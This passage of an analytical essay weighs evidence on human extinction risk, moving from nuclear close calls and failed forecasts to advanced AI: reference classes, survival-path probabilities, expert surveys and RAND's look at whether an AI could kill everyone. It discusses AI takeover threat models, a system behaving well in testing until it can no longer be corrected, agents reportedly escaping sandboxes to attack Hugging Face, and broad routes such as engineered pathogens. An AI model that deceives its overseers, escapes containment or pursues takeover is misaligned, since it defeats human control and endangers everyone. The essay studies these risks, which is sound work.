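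By this test, the North Carolina crash is worrying evidence about the bombs of 1961. The false alarm of June 1980 is slightly reassuring about the warning system, because other sensors contradicted it within minutes. The four-safeguard model is too simple for a real crash, which can trip several switches at once. But if one accident can do that, the safeguards were less independent than their designers hoped, which is also worrying.

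The Synergist's *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015) suggests that people who already know an activity is dangerous take a near miss as a warning, while people who don't know take it as a sign that the risk is low. Both reactions can be sensible, depending on what people believed beforehand. A newcomer who assumed that any false alarm would lead to war should be reassured by the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but a general who assumed that false alarms never reached the bomber crews should not. CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge, accepts both that cool heads tend to prevail at each stage and that there have been too many incidents for comfort.

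Secrecy distorts the record more than observer selection does. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, points out that the people involved have strong reasons to hide close calls, and that some never learn they nearly caused one. He expects a fuller list to help set a lower bound on the risk. It would set a lower bound on the number of incidents. But the hidden incidents didn't lead to war either, so finding more of them would also suggest that each was less likely to do so.

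Bennett's list also includes twelve episodes in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons deliberately. Eisenhower considered it to end the Korean War, and in 1973 Golda Meir refused to authorise preparations for a demonstration blast. An estimate based only on false alarms omits these episodes, in which better radars and computer chips would have made no difference to the leaders' decisions.

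Observer selection has almost no effect on the record of small nuclear attacks. Some of the wars that could have grown out of these incidents would have stopped after one or a few weapons, and nearly everyone would have survived. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the close calls had often come very close to launch, we might expect at least one to have ended in a small nuclear attack.

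*The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Leaders who take 81 years of peace as proof of safety could make the coming decades less safe.

### Russell's three futures

In the middle of the twentieth century, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, there would be one of three outcomes by the end of the century: human life would end, a catastrophic loss of population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government would rule the world and control all the major weapons. His argument was cogent, but none of the three outcomes occurred.

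Two of the futures Russell forecast, barbarism and world government, would have left people alive to check, and neither happened. A defender of Russell could say that survivors were bound to find no extinction, but that doesn't explain the absence of the other two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russell gave extinction 50%, barbarism 15%, world government 30% and anything else 5%, while a sceptic gave "anything else" 90% and extinction 1%. What happened was then 18 times as likely on the sceptic's view. If we leave out the worlds where everyone died, Russell's 5% becomes 10% and the sceptic's 90% becomes 91%, so the evidence still favours the sceptic by about nine to one.

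If Russell had predicted only that everyone would probably be dead by 2000, leaving out the worlds where nobody survived would have removed all the evidence against him. A warning is easier to evaluate if it includes a prediction about what survivors would see. Russell made such a prediction, and it failed because he overlooked the possibility of rival nuclear powers coexisting for decades without fighting or uniting, but that oversight doesn't show that the danger was small.

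Fear of war may also have helped to prevent it. After the 1983 television film *The Day After* showed Americans a nuclear attack on Kansas, a panel that included Henry Kissinger and Carl Sagan discussed the danger on air. If warnings like these made leaders more careful, we should judge the forecasts by what would have happened without the warnings, which nobody observed. This doesn't defend all of Russell's prediction, however, because he had said that only a world government would save us, and people got through the century without one.

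## Advanced AI: which past cases it resembles

People now cite Russell's forecast, along with many other failed warnings, against fears of AI. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that such fears repeat the myth of Prometheus, and that fire became a foundation of civilisation even though it can burn down cities. In the Munk Debate on AI the same year, Yann LeCun recalled that Socrates opposed writing, that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press, and that people once thought train passengers would not be able to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thought AI was different because it might design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers 50 years earlier.

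### The argument from false alarms

Neither Andreessen nor LeCun set the argument out formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

The examples don't support the first premise very well. Writing, printing, trains and computers are on the list because they turned out to be safe. Someone could instead list airships, pesticides that poisoned people and food additives that caused cancer, and conclude that people usually underestimate risks. Treating either list as typical is survivorship bias.

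Unlike the survivor argument, this objection doesn't depend on extinct observers. Many people outlived the airships, and the records still exist. A historian could correct the bias by collecting every serious warning about a new technology and counting how many came true. Without that total, we can learn little from a list of false alarms. Fifty false alarms out of 55 warnings would mean that people nearly always exaggerate, while fifty out of 500 would mean that the warnings were right nine times out of ten.

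Adding airships to the list doesn't help with extinction, however, because no warning of human extinction has ever come true. If survival is evidence, as Thomas argues, those failed warnings should count as evidence too, but how much depends on how many of them resembled the present ones. According to *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about this argument, most predictions of doom have been religious, and only a handful had the support of many relevant experts. It lists these as overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war, and says that people averted or reduced the last three by acting on the warnings.

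The list comes from memory, and calling all three of those dangers threats to human existence is an exaggeration. But if there have been only about four comparable warnings, the fact that none came true is weak evidence against the next one. The Jeffreys prior would still give it a 10% chance of coming true.

Warnings about AI also recur. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one wave of public alarm a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in giant AI experiments. Where the earlier waves were about superintelligence, they repeated one prediction about systems that nobody has built yet. That prediction has neither come true nor failed, so it is too early to call those waves false alarms.

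The history of technology also supports the opposite conclusion. *Memetic Judo #1* credits the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy with the idea of a technology's "blast radius". A sword can do more damage than a club, an explosion at a TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities. If the trend continues, some technology will eventually be able to destroy everything. This argument is a simple extrapolation, no more rigorous than LeCun's. To choose between them, we need to know what made the earlier technologies safe.

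### When trial and error works

A defender of LeCun could say that many of those technologies were unsafe at first and that people made them safe by trial and error. Engines caught fire many times before engineers learned to add firewalls and extinguishers. On this view, past warnings were often reasonable but didn't come true because people fixed the problems, and people will fix AI's problems too.

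This is a better argument, but it holds only where trial and error works. People have to survive a failure, notice it, find its cause and make a change before something worse happens. With today's AI, they usually can. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which developers have to test in real conditions so that the systems can learn from failures. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, engineers were also free to investigate, and LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes is the kind of diagnosis that leads to a repair.

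An AI takeover would not allow trial and error, because by definition people would not regain control. Trial and error could prevent a takeover only if smaller failures came first and resembled it closely enough for people to learn what to fix. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether that would happen. A system that understood that its developers would correct bad behaviour might behave well until they could no longer correct it, in which case its record during testing would be misleading.

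The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere couldn't use trial and error either, so they relied on calculation. The 2016 talk *Superintelligence*, published by Idle Words, attributes their confidence to a fairly good understanding of the laws of nuclear reactions. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. So neither trial and error nor calculation, the usual ways of showing that a technology is safe, is fully available for superintelligence, though this doesn't show that it would be dangerous.

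### AI as a normal technology

LeCun draws his examples from a very broad class, new technologies in general. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, chose a narrower class in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies even though both transformed society. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

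Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that a new ability takes time to affect the world. Someone has to turn it into a product, then people have to learn to use it, and then companies, laws and institutions have to change. Each stage limits the pace, so they expect transformation to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

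They also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Risks arise when people deploy AI, which gives companies and governments many chances to intervene. They think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this does not seem "particularly hard". They consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

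Narayanan has kept this view as AI has improved. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". That September, Narayanan wrote in a note that AI was nowhere near an intelligence explosion, in which AI would improve itself faster and faster. Narayanan's evidence was that many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, yet they still need people and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and considers this human bottleneck essential for control.

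According to the same note, that control could end if AI carried out the whole process of building its successor, known as full recursive self-improvement. The balance between people and AI "can break" in that case, so Narayanan considers the process a good target for regulation. The 2025 guide had already acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

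*AI as Normal Technology* describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. So someone can accept it as the most likely future and still think there is a serious chance of disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong.

A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology, and that a transformation can take decades and still be unlike any before it. The critic doubts that electricity is the right comparison, because earlier technologies helped people think and act, whereas AI can do the thinking itself. The critic also objects that if past continuity ruled out a break, no change could ever be greater than those before it.

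The critic also cites chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a person and a computer, which he argued could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, according to the critic, the human partner added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, where computing speed is decisive, but think people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in many other areas. As a counterexample, the critic cites predicting the shapes of proteins, where human efforts had stalled at about 40% accuracy before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

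Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is most useful for predicting how quickly AI will change the economy, and much less useful for estimating the risk of extinction. Electricity can't kill everyone because a shock doesn't spread from one victim to the next, and that would still be true if every house had got electricity in a week. Another technology could be adopted as slowly as electricity was without having this limit on the harm it can do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The safety argument therefore depends on whether people can control very capable systems. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against the claim that risks come from deployment, because the agents were supposed to be in sealed environments at the time.

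### The causes of past catastrophes

Steinhardt thinks that being new isn't enough to justify estimating AI's risk far above the historical rate of catastrophes, but that sharing traits with past causes of mass death can be. He lists eleven catastrophes since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity, a rate of about 2% a year.

Steinhardt finds that the frequency of catastrophes falls roughly in proportion to their severity, which implies about a 0.2% chance each year of one that kills 10% of humanity, or 5% over 25 years. This estimate is partly an extrapolation, because the worst of the eleven catastrophes, the Second World War, killed about 3%. The only two events on his full list that killed over 10% were the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, both well before 1500.

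The pattern for smaller disasters does not extend to extinction. If it did, the chance of a disaster that killed everyone would be 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. Humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would then have been e^(−40), which is less than one in a hundred million billion. Killing the last survivors must therefore be much harder than the pattern implies, at least for the causes people have faced so far.

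AI has several of the traits Steinhardt looks for. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, as a new disease can. He thinks developers could probably train AI systems to coordinate in far larger groups than people, who evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150. AI could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of extinction. The 5% comes from historical data and the extra 10 points from his own judgement.

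He also studied the extinction of other species. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey becomes scarce. Diseases face a similar limit when they run out of hosts. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the published version of his post, he concludes that when one species drives another extinct, the victim has usually had no time to adapt, and the species that kills it can usually reproduce without it.

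Today's AI meets the first condition but not the second. It runs on chips that people make and power that people supply, so killing everyone would soon shut it down. A superintelligence with robots that could run mines, factories and power stations would not depend on us in that way. We can use the second condition, unlike novelty, to work out what to watch for.

### Species lost to a more capable one

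In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff uses comparisons like these to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly what others call superintelligence, causes human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff estimates how often something comparable to extinction has happened in each of several reference classes, weights the estimates by how relevant they seem, and averages them. The result is a starting point that people can adjust in light of other arguments.

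| Reference class | Range of estimates over 50 years | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Species lost after a more capable one arrived | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |
| Incidents with current AI | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other suggested causes of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

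The figures for past inventions come from the Jeffreys prior, which gives 0.6% if humanity has survived about 80 threatening inventions and 6.3% if it has survived about seven. The product class includes recalled cars and withdrawn drugs, whose defects are a poor guide to the risk from a superintelligence. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, followed by the class of other suggested causes of extinction.

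Across all the classes, the ordinary average is about 4% and the geometric average is about 0.03%. As with Grilo's estimate of nuclear risk, the ordinary average is the right one if the weights express how much we believe in each class. Freitas-Groff's 10-year and 50-year averages together imply that the species class has slightly over half the weight. That class accounts for about 95% of the 4%, so the overall figure depends heavily on how closely AI resembles a new species.

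The species figures start with the spread of humans around the world, when about half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after people arrived. Other intelligent species have not done anything similar, so Freitas-Groff also divides the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, to get 6.25%, and by 450, the approximate number of primate species, to get 0.11%. Another estimate uses island birds, whose chance of extinction rose by about 0.6 percentage points for each mammal predator that people introduced.

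The estimate depends on whether we divide by eight. Dividing treats superintelligence as a random draw from the eight great ape species, seven of which have not wiped out any other species. That seems to understate the risk, because people who fear superintelligence think it would be able to keep inventing better tools and strategies, the ability that made humans unusual among apes. But if we don't divide, the class has only one member, and one case is weak evidence of how often something happens.

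The animals that people wiped out also differed from us. A table in Steinhardt's draft shows that between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, 79% of mammal species weighing over a tonne died out, but only 36% of those between 50 and 150 kilograms and 10% of those between 10 and 50. People are at the lighter end of that range, and we are far more numerous and widespread than any of those animals were. But only 5% of species died out in sub-Saharan Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, compared with 67% in Australia and its neighbouring islands. We have had no time to adapt to superintelligence, so in that respect we are more like the animals of Australia.

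Observer selection doesn't distort this record, because people were not the victims. The record therefore gives a base rate for extinction that includes actual extinctions, which is rare. The uncertainty is about how well AI fits this reference class.

Freitas-Groff finds AI control more likely than extinction. The same exercise suggests that superhuman AGI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people, with averages of about 16% to 26%. A species can lose control without going extinct. Gorillas, for example, still exist, but their survival now depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do.

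### A small weight on a dangerous class

Nobody knows which class superintelligence belongs to, so a sensible estimate has to include several. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives 90% weight to a class of technologies that carry no risk of extinction, 9% to a class with a 0.1% risk and 1% to a class with a 50% risk. The total risk is

0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00509

or about 0.5%. The last class provides 98% of that, even though it has only 1% of the weight.

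Better information about the first two classes would hardly change the total. If the middle class turned out to be completely safe, the total would fall from 0.509% to 0.5%. If the weight on the dangerous class fell from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 0.06%, and if it rose to 2%, the total would double. The total therefore depends much more on how sure we can be that AI belongs with electricity and the internet than on how safe those technologies are.

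The median outcome is therefore also a poor guide to the risk. The person in the example is 90% confident that AI poses no threat of extinction and could agree with nearly everything in *AI as Normal Technology*, but would still put the risk at 1 in 200, far above any serious estimate for electricity.

The 1% weight isn't automatic, and most frightening stories deserve far less. This answers the objection that the method lets any frightening story dominate the estimate as long as nobody can disprove it. For electricity, we understand how the harm works well enough to assign a tiny weight. For AI, the dangerous class has at least one real precedent, the spread of humans. Freitas-Groff concludes that concern about AI doesn't rely on multiplying enormous stakes by a negligible probability, but also that most of the classes don't support odds of doom above one half.

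General scepticism about dramatic predictions is a fair reason to choose a low weight. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, starts from the principle that "crazy things rarely happen" and is broadly sceptical that superintelligence will soon transform the world. But Williams finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive, and thinks the possibility that they are wrong should count heavily in collective decisions. General scepticism alone isn't precise enough to justify lowering the weight in the example from 1% to 0.1%, which would require being ten times as sure.

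### Survival alongside today's AI

People have lived with powerful chatbots for about four years, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and no AI has caused a global catastrophe. If we treat each year as a trial, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 53% a year on the chance of extinction. The bound is this high because the record is so short.

We know much more than that about today's systems, because hundreds of millions of people use them and researchers test them constantly. An AI that could kill everyone could presumably also kill a million people, and the survivors of a smaller disaster would have noticed it. No such disaster has happened, which is good evidence that systems of today's ability don't cause mass deaths in the ways people now use them. Observer selection barely weakens this evidence.

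That evidence is hard to extend to superintelligence. If cyclists have crossed a footbridge for four years, their survival is good evidence that it can carry bicycles, but not that it can carry lorries. Someone watching from the riverbank could predict what would happen to a lorry no better than the cyclists could. Similarly, Thomas's Jill could watch the Earth safely from Mars and still not know whether superintelligence would be safe. Observer selection can't explain her uncertainty, because she would be there to see either result.

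In the invented mixture, the 50% risk applies to superintelligence. Someone who put AI in that class would have expected four years without an extinction just as confidently as someone who thought AI was harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and those four years barely change the weights. If a superintelligence arrived and people survived it, the weight on the dangerous class would fall from 1% to about 0.5%, and the estimated risk from the next similar system from 0.51% to about 0.26%.

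How far today's record applies to later systems depends on why today's systems are safe. They may be safe because they have no tendency to seek power, in which case later systems might be safe too. Or they may just be too weak, and too dependent on people, to do much damage, and that protection would disappear as they improved. We would expect people to have survived so far under either explanation, so survival doesn't help us choose between them. Incidents and tests are more useful. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against the first explanation, though weaker evidence if LeCun is right that the agents did only what their developers had asked.

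AI systems are also changing quickly. Williams cites figures from METR, which measures AI abilities, on the length of software tasks that the best systems can complete half the time. That length, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. At that rate it grows 8- to 16-fold a year, so a year of safe use soon becomes evidence about systems much weaker than the latest ones. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025.

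If AI improves in small steps, each new system will be only slightly more capable than one people have already lived with safely, and the safety record can grow along with the technology. Narayanan expects roughly this. After a large jump, people would have to rely on evidence about much weaker systems. Williams reports METR's assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people, but this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

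## Advanced AI: estimates made without a record

The past cases that people compare with superintelligence suggest risks anywhere from almost zero to more than half, so anyone who wants a single figure has to rely on judgement. One common method is to split the path to extinction into steps and estimate each step separately. A simple version has four: someone builds a superintelligence, it acts against human interests, people fail to stop it, and everyone dies. If S, A, F and D stand for these steps, the chance of extinction is

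P(S) × P(A given S) × P(F given S and A) × P(D given S, A and F)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four chances are 80%, 30%, 40% and 10%. Multiplied together, they give a chance of extinction of just under 1%. The first three give a 9.6% chance of an AI takeover, and the last is the chance that a takeover causes extinction. Two people could agree on the chance of a takeover and still differ a hundredfold on the chance of extinction.

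When an estimate multiplies the chances of several steps, each chance should assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to forget. Engineers catch most faults in ordinary software, but a superintelligence that had turned against people would presumably try to avoid detection, so using the success rate for ordinary faults would underestimate the risk. Adding steps can also make the total misleadingly low. Ten steps with a 50% chance each give about 1 in 1,000, and a sceptic can always think of another. If a new step nearly always follows from the earlier ones, its chance should be close to 100%, and adding it should hardly change the total.

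El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, objects that nobody has observed any of the early steps. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and El Louadi counts its absence in the 60 years since as evidence against it. But for most of that time no AI could do useful research, so those years hardly count as trials. He also wrote, in November 2025, that people alone controlled the pace of AI progress. By 2026, METR thought that AI was probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration. His objection still holds for superintelligence, because nobody has built it and there is therefore no direct evidence of what it would do.

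### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. They find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
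- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that would.

AI destroys humanity only if all four of these ways to survive fail. The probability of that is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ways have failed. The table shows five sets of inputs from the paper.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
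|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, for example, the sum is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The strong optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, where the two differ only by a factor of about three.)

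Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of destruction is at least 5%, and that the strong optimist, who puts it lower, is too confident. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance, there is a 20% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful. To keep the chance of destruction below 5%, the optimist must then be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work in that case.

There are reasons to doubt each of four ways humanity might survive advanced AI: a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight. AI may help to improve AI, which makes a plateau less likely, and even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and factories could be dangerous. A ban would have to hold everywhere, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. Alignment is difficult partly because people and AI may compete for resources, and because people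 plan to keep AI under control, which gives an AI with different goals a reason to resist. Oversight relies on people and switches that can fail, and new abilities may sometimes develop faster than the safeguards.

Their case against oversight depends heavily on considering a period of a few thousand years. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 10% over a century but 95% over 3,000 years. Someone could therefore accept a 5% chance of destruction over the whole period and still think the chance this century is very small.

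The paper also defines "destruction" more broadly than extinction. It includes a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. If a quarter of such outcomes were extinctions (another invented number), the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of destruction would mean about a 1.6% chance of extinction.

The method can also go wrong when someone is unsure of the inputs. Suppose a person thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist are equally likely to be right. Averaging their two results gives about a 33% chance that all four ways of surviving fail. Averaging their inputs first gives each way a 50% chance of working, the same as the moderate optimist, and the chance that all four fail comes out at 6.25%. This figure is too low because if the technical plateau failed, that would suggest the pessimist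 was right, and the person should then give the next way an 18% chance, not 50%. Doubts that affect all four ways at once make the risk much higher than multiplying the averages suggests.

The table shows what a low estimate requires, but not which inputs to use. With equal inputs, a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction requires 82% confidence that each of the four obstacles would hold. Being almost certain that just one would hold is also enough. For extinction specifically, the paper leaves out a fifth obstacle, the difficulty of killing everyone.

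### Whether AI could kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would try. Vermeer explains in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear weapons, diseases and climate change as possible means.

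RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI probably could not cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would send up less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Grilo and Rodriguez argue much the same about nuclear war in general, so putting an AI in charge of the launch would not by itself make such a war much more lethal.

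The RAND team worried more about diseases. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone. Two such pathogens, acting independently, would leave about 80 people. In practice they would not act independently, because a community that escaped the first by isolating itself on a remote island would probably escape the second the same way. The hardest part of killing everyone would be reaching people who were hiding.

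The third possibility was that an AI could manufacture enough of some extremely potent greenhouse gas to make the Earth uninhabitable. The team concluded that causing extinction would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. It would need to have extinction as a goal, control the necessary weapons or factories, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after humans were gone.

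The result makes accidental extinction look unlikely, and it is some evidence against a sudden attack by a system only slightly more capable than people. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the team could assess only ways of causing extinction that people already understand.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a different objection, that an AI need not kill everyone quickly. Once people had permanently lost control, it could take as long as it needed. It could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides with very simple technology, and it could search for the last survivors for centuries. Hiding on an island is a good defence against a pandemic that eventually ends, but not against an AI that stays in power and has aircraft. If this is right, the physical difficulty of killing everyone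 mostly protects people before a takeover, and afterwards their survival depends on the AI's goals.

### Whether a takeover would leave survivors

Some people who expect an AI takeover think it would probably leave many people alive, mainly because the AI would lose little by sparing humanity. An AI that could use the resources of other planets and stars might need to give up only a billionth of what it had to leave people the Earth. Even a slight concern for human life, perhaps picked up from human writing during training, could be enough for it to do so. Successful coups often involve little killing, and an AI that gained power gradually might not need violence.

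One reply is that a slight preference for something doesn't guarantee it a small share of resources. Someone who likes peaches a hundred times as much as apples may buy only peaches, instead of spending one dollar in a hundred on apples. An AI with a weak preference for people might find a use for the Earth that it preferred a little more. It might also care about humanity in a distorted way that people would find horrifying.

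The comparison with coups is also weak. A coup leader needs a population to govern and tax, but an AI with enough robots would not. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity might also have reason to kill most people, to stop them from firing missiles at its data centres or building a rival.

An AI with that last motive seems to have little reason to kill everyone. After the first few billion deaths, scattered survivors without industry would be little threat, so killing them would make the AI hardly any safer. Extinction would be more likely if the AI wanted it for its own sake, or if it reshaped the planet without caring who still lived there. For example, it might cover the land with factories and power plants until nobody could grow food. A takeover could easily be far more lethal than a nuclear war, which leaves survivors alone to rebuild, but there is no good reason to assume it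 would kill everyone.

### What researchers and forecasters say

In November 2026, Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He was talking about takeover and gave no number, so his warning isn't an estimate of extinction risk.

The same month, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reported the answers 241 language models gave to a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers, about the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk points out that the answers are not independent, since the models were probably trained on the published surveys. Their agreement is therefore no reason to think that 10% is right.

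The Anthropic researchers made their statements on 8 September. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the current risks low. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in the next few years, as VandeHei and Allen report, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

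Other researchers gave higher figures that month. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure works out to about 33% a year, about thirty times Hubinger's rate, though Hubinger's estimate didn't depend on that condition.

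Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, told CNN in August that the chance of doom was between 10% and 20%. In the same interview, as Scribner reports, he said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

These people know a great deal about AI, and some have seen systems that the public hasn't. But people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe and to speak out about it, so this group is not a random sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much selection can matter. Before the talks at a 2026 Harvard event on the subject, the audience's average estimate was 50.5%, on a question close to the one Kauk used. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2%.

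The Forecasting Research Institute chose its panel more carefully. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people. The bottom row, which assumes no scenario, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

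| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Not specified | 0.3% | 2% | – |

These figures are for a global catastrophe, so the experts' estimates for extinction should be lower. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and roughly 30% if it was slow.

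Estimates are much higher when the threshold for harm is lower. The same experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, in which a catastrophe could mean a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people alive), $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Scribner printed a chart from that study in an article on how AI could kill everyone, where a hurried reader could easily mistake the figure of 21.5% for a chance of extinction.

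The largest surveys are of AI researchers. In the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, the median estimate was at least 10%. Kauk reused a question from the previous survey, conducted in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 2,778 researchers took part, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who answered that question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk notes that nine-tenths of their answers were between 0% and 70%.

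The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high figures. Someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that they should take the ordinary average of the estimates from two equally credible models of nuclear war. But the mean also gives a lot of weight to anyone who answered 90% without much thought.

The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs these surveys, says that the 2023 researchers answered four differently worded questions about such outcomes, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of words, but it may still depend on asking for a percentage. A comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that members of the public answer differently when asked for odds, such as "1 in a million". People who think in whole percentages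 can't easily express a very small risk.

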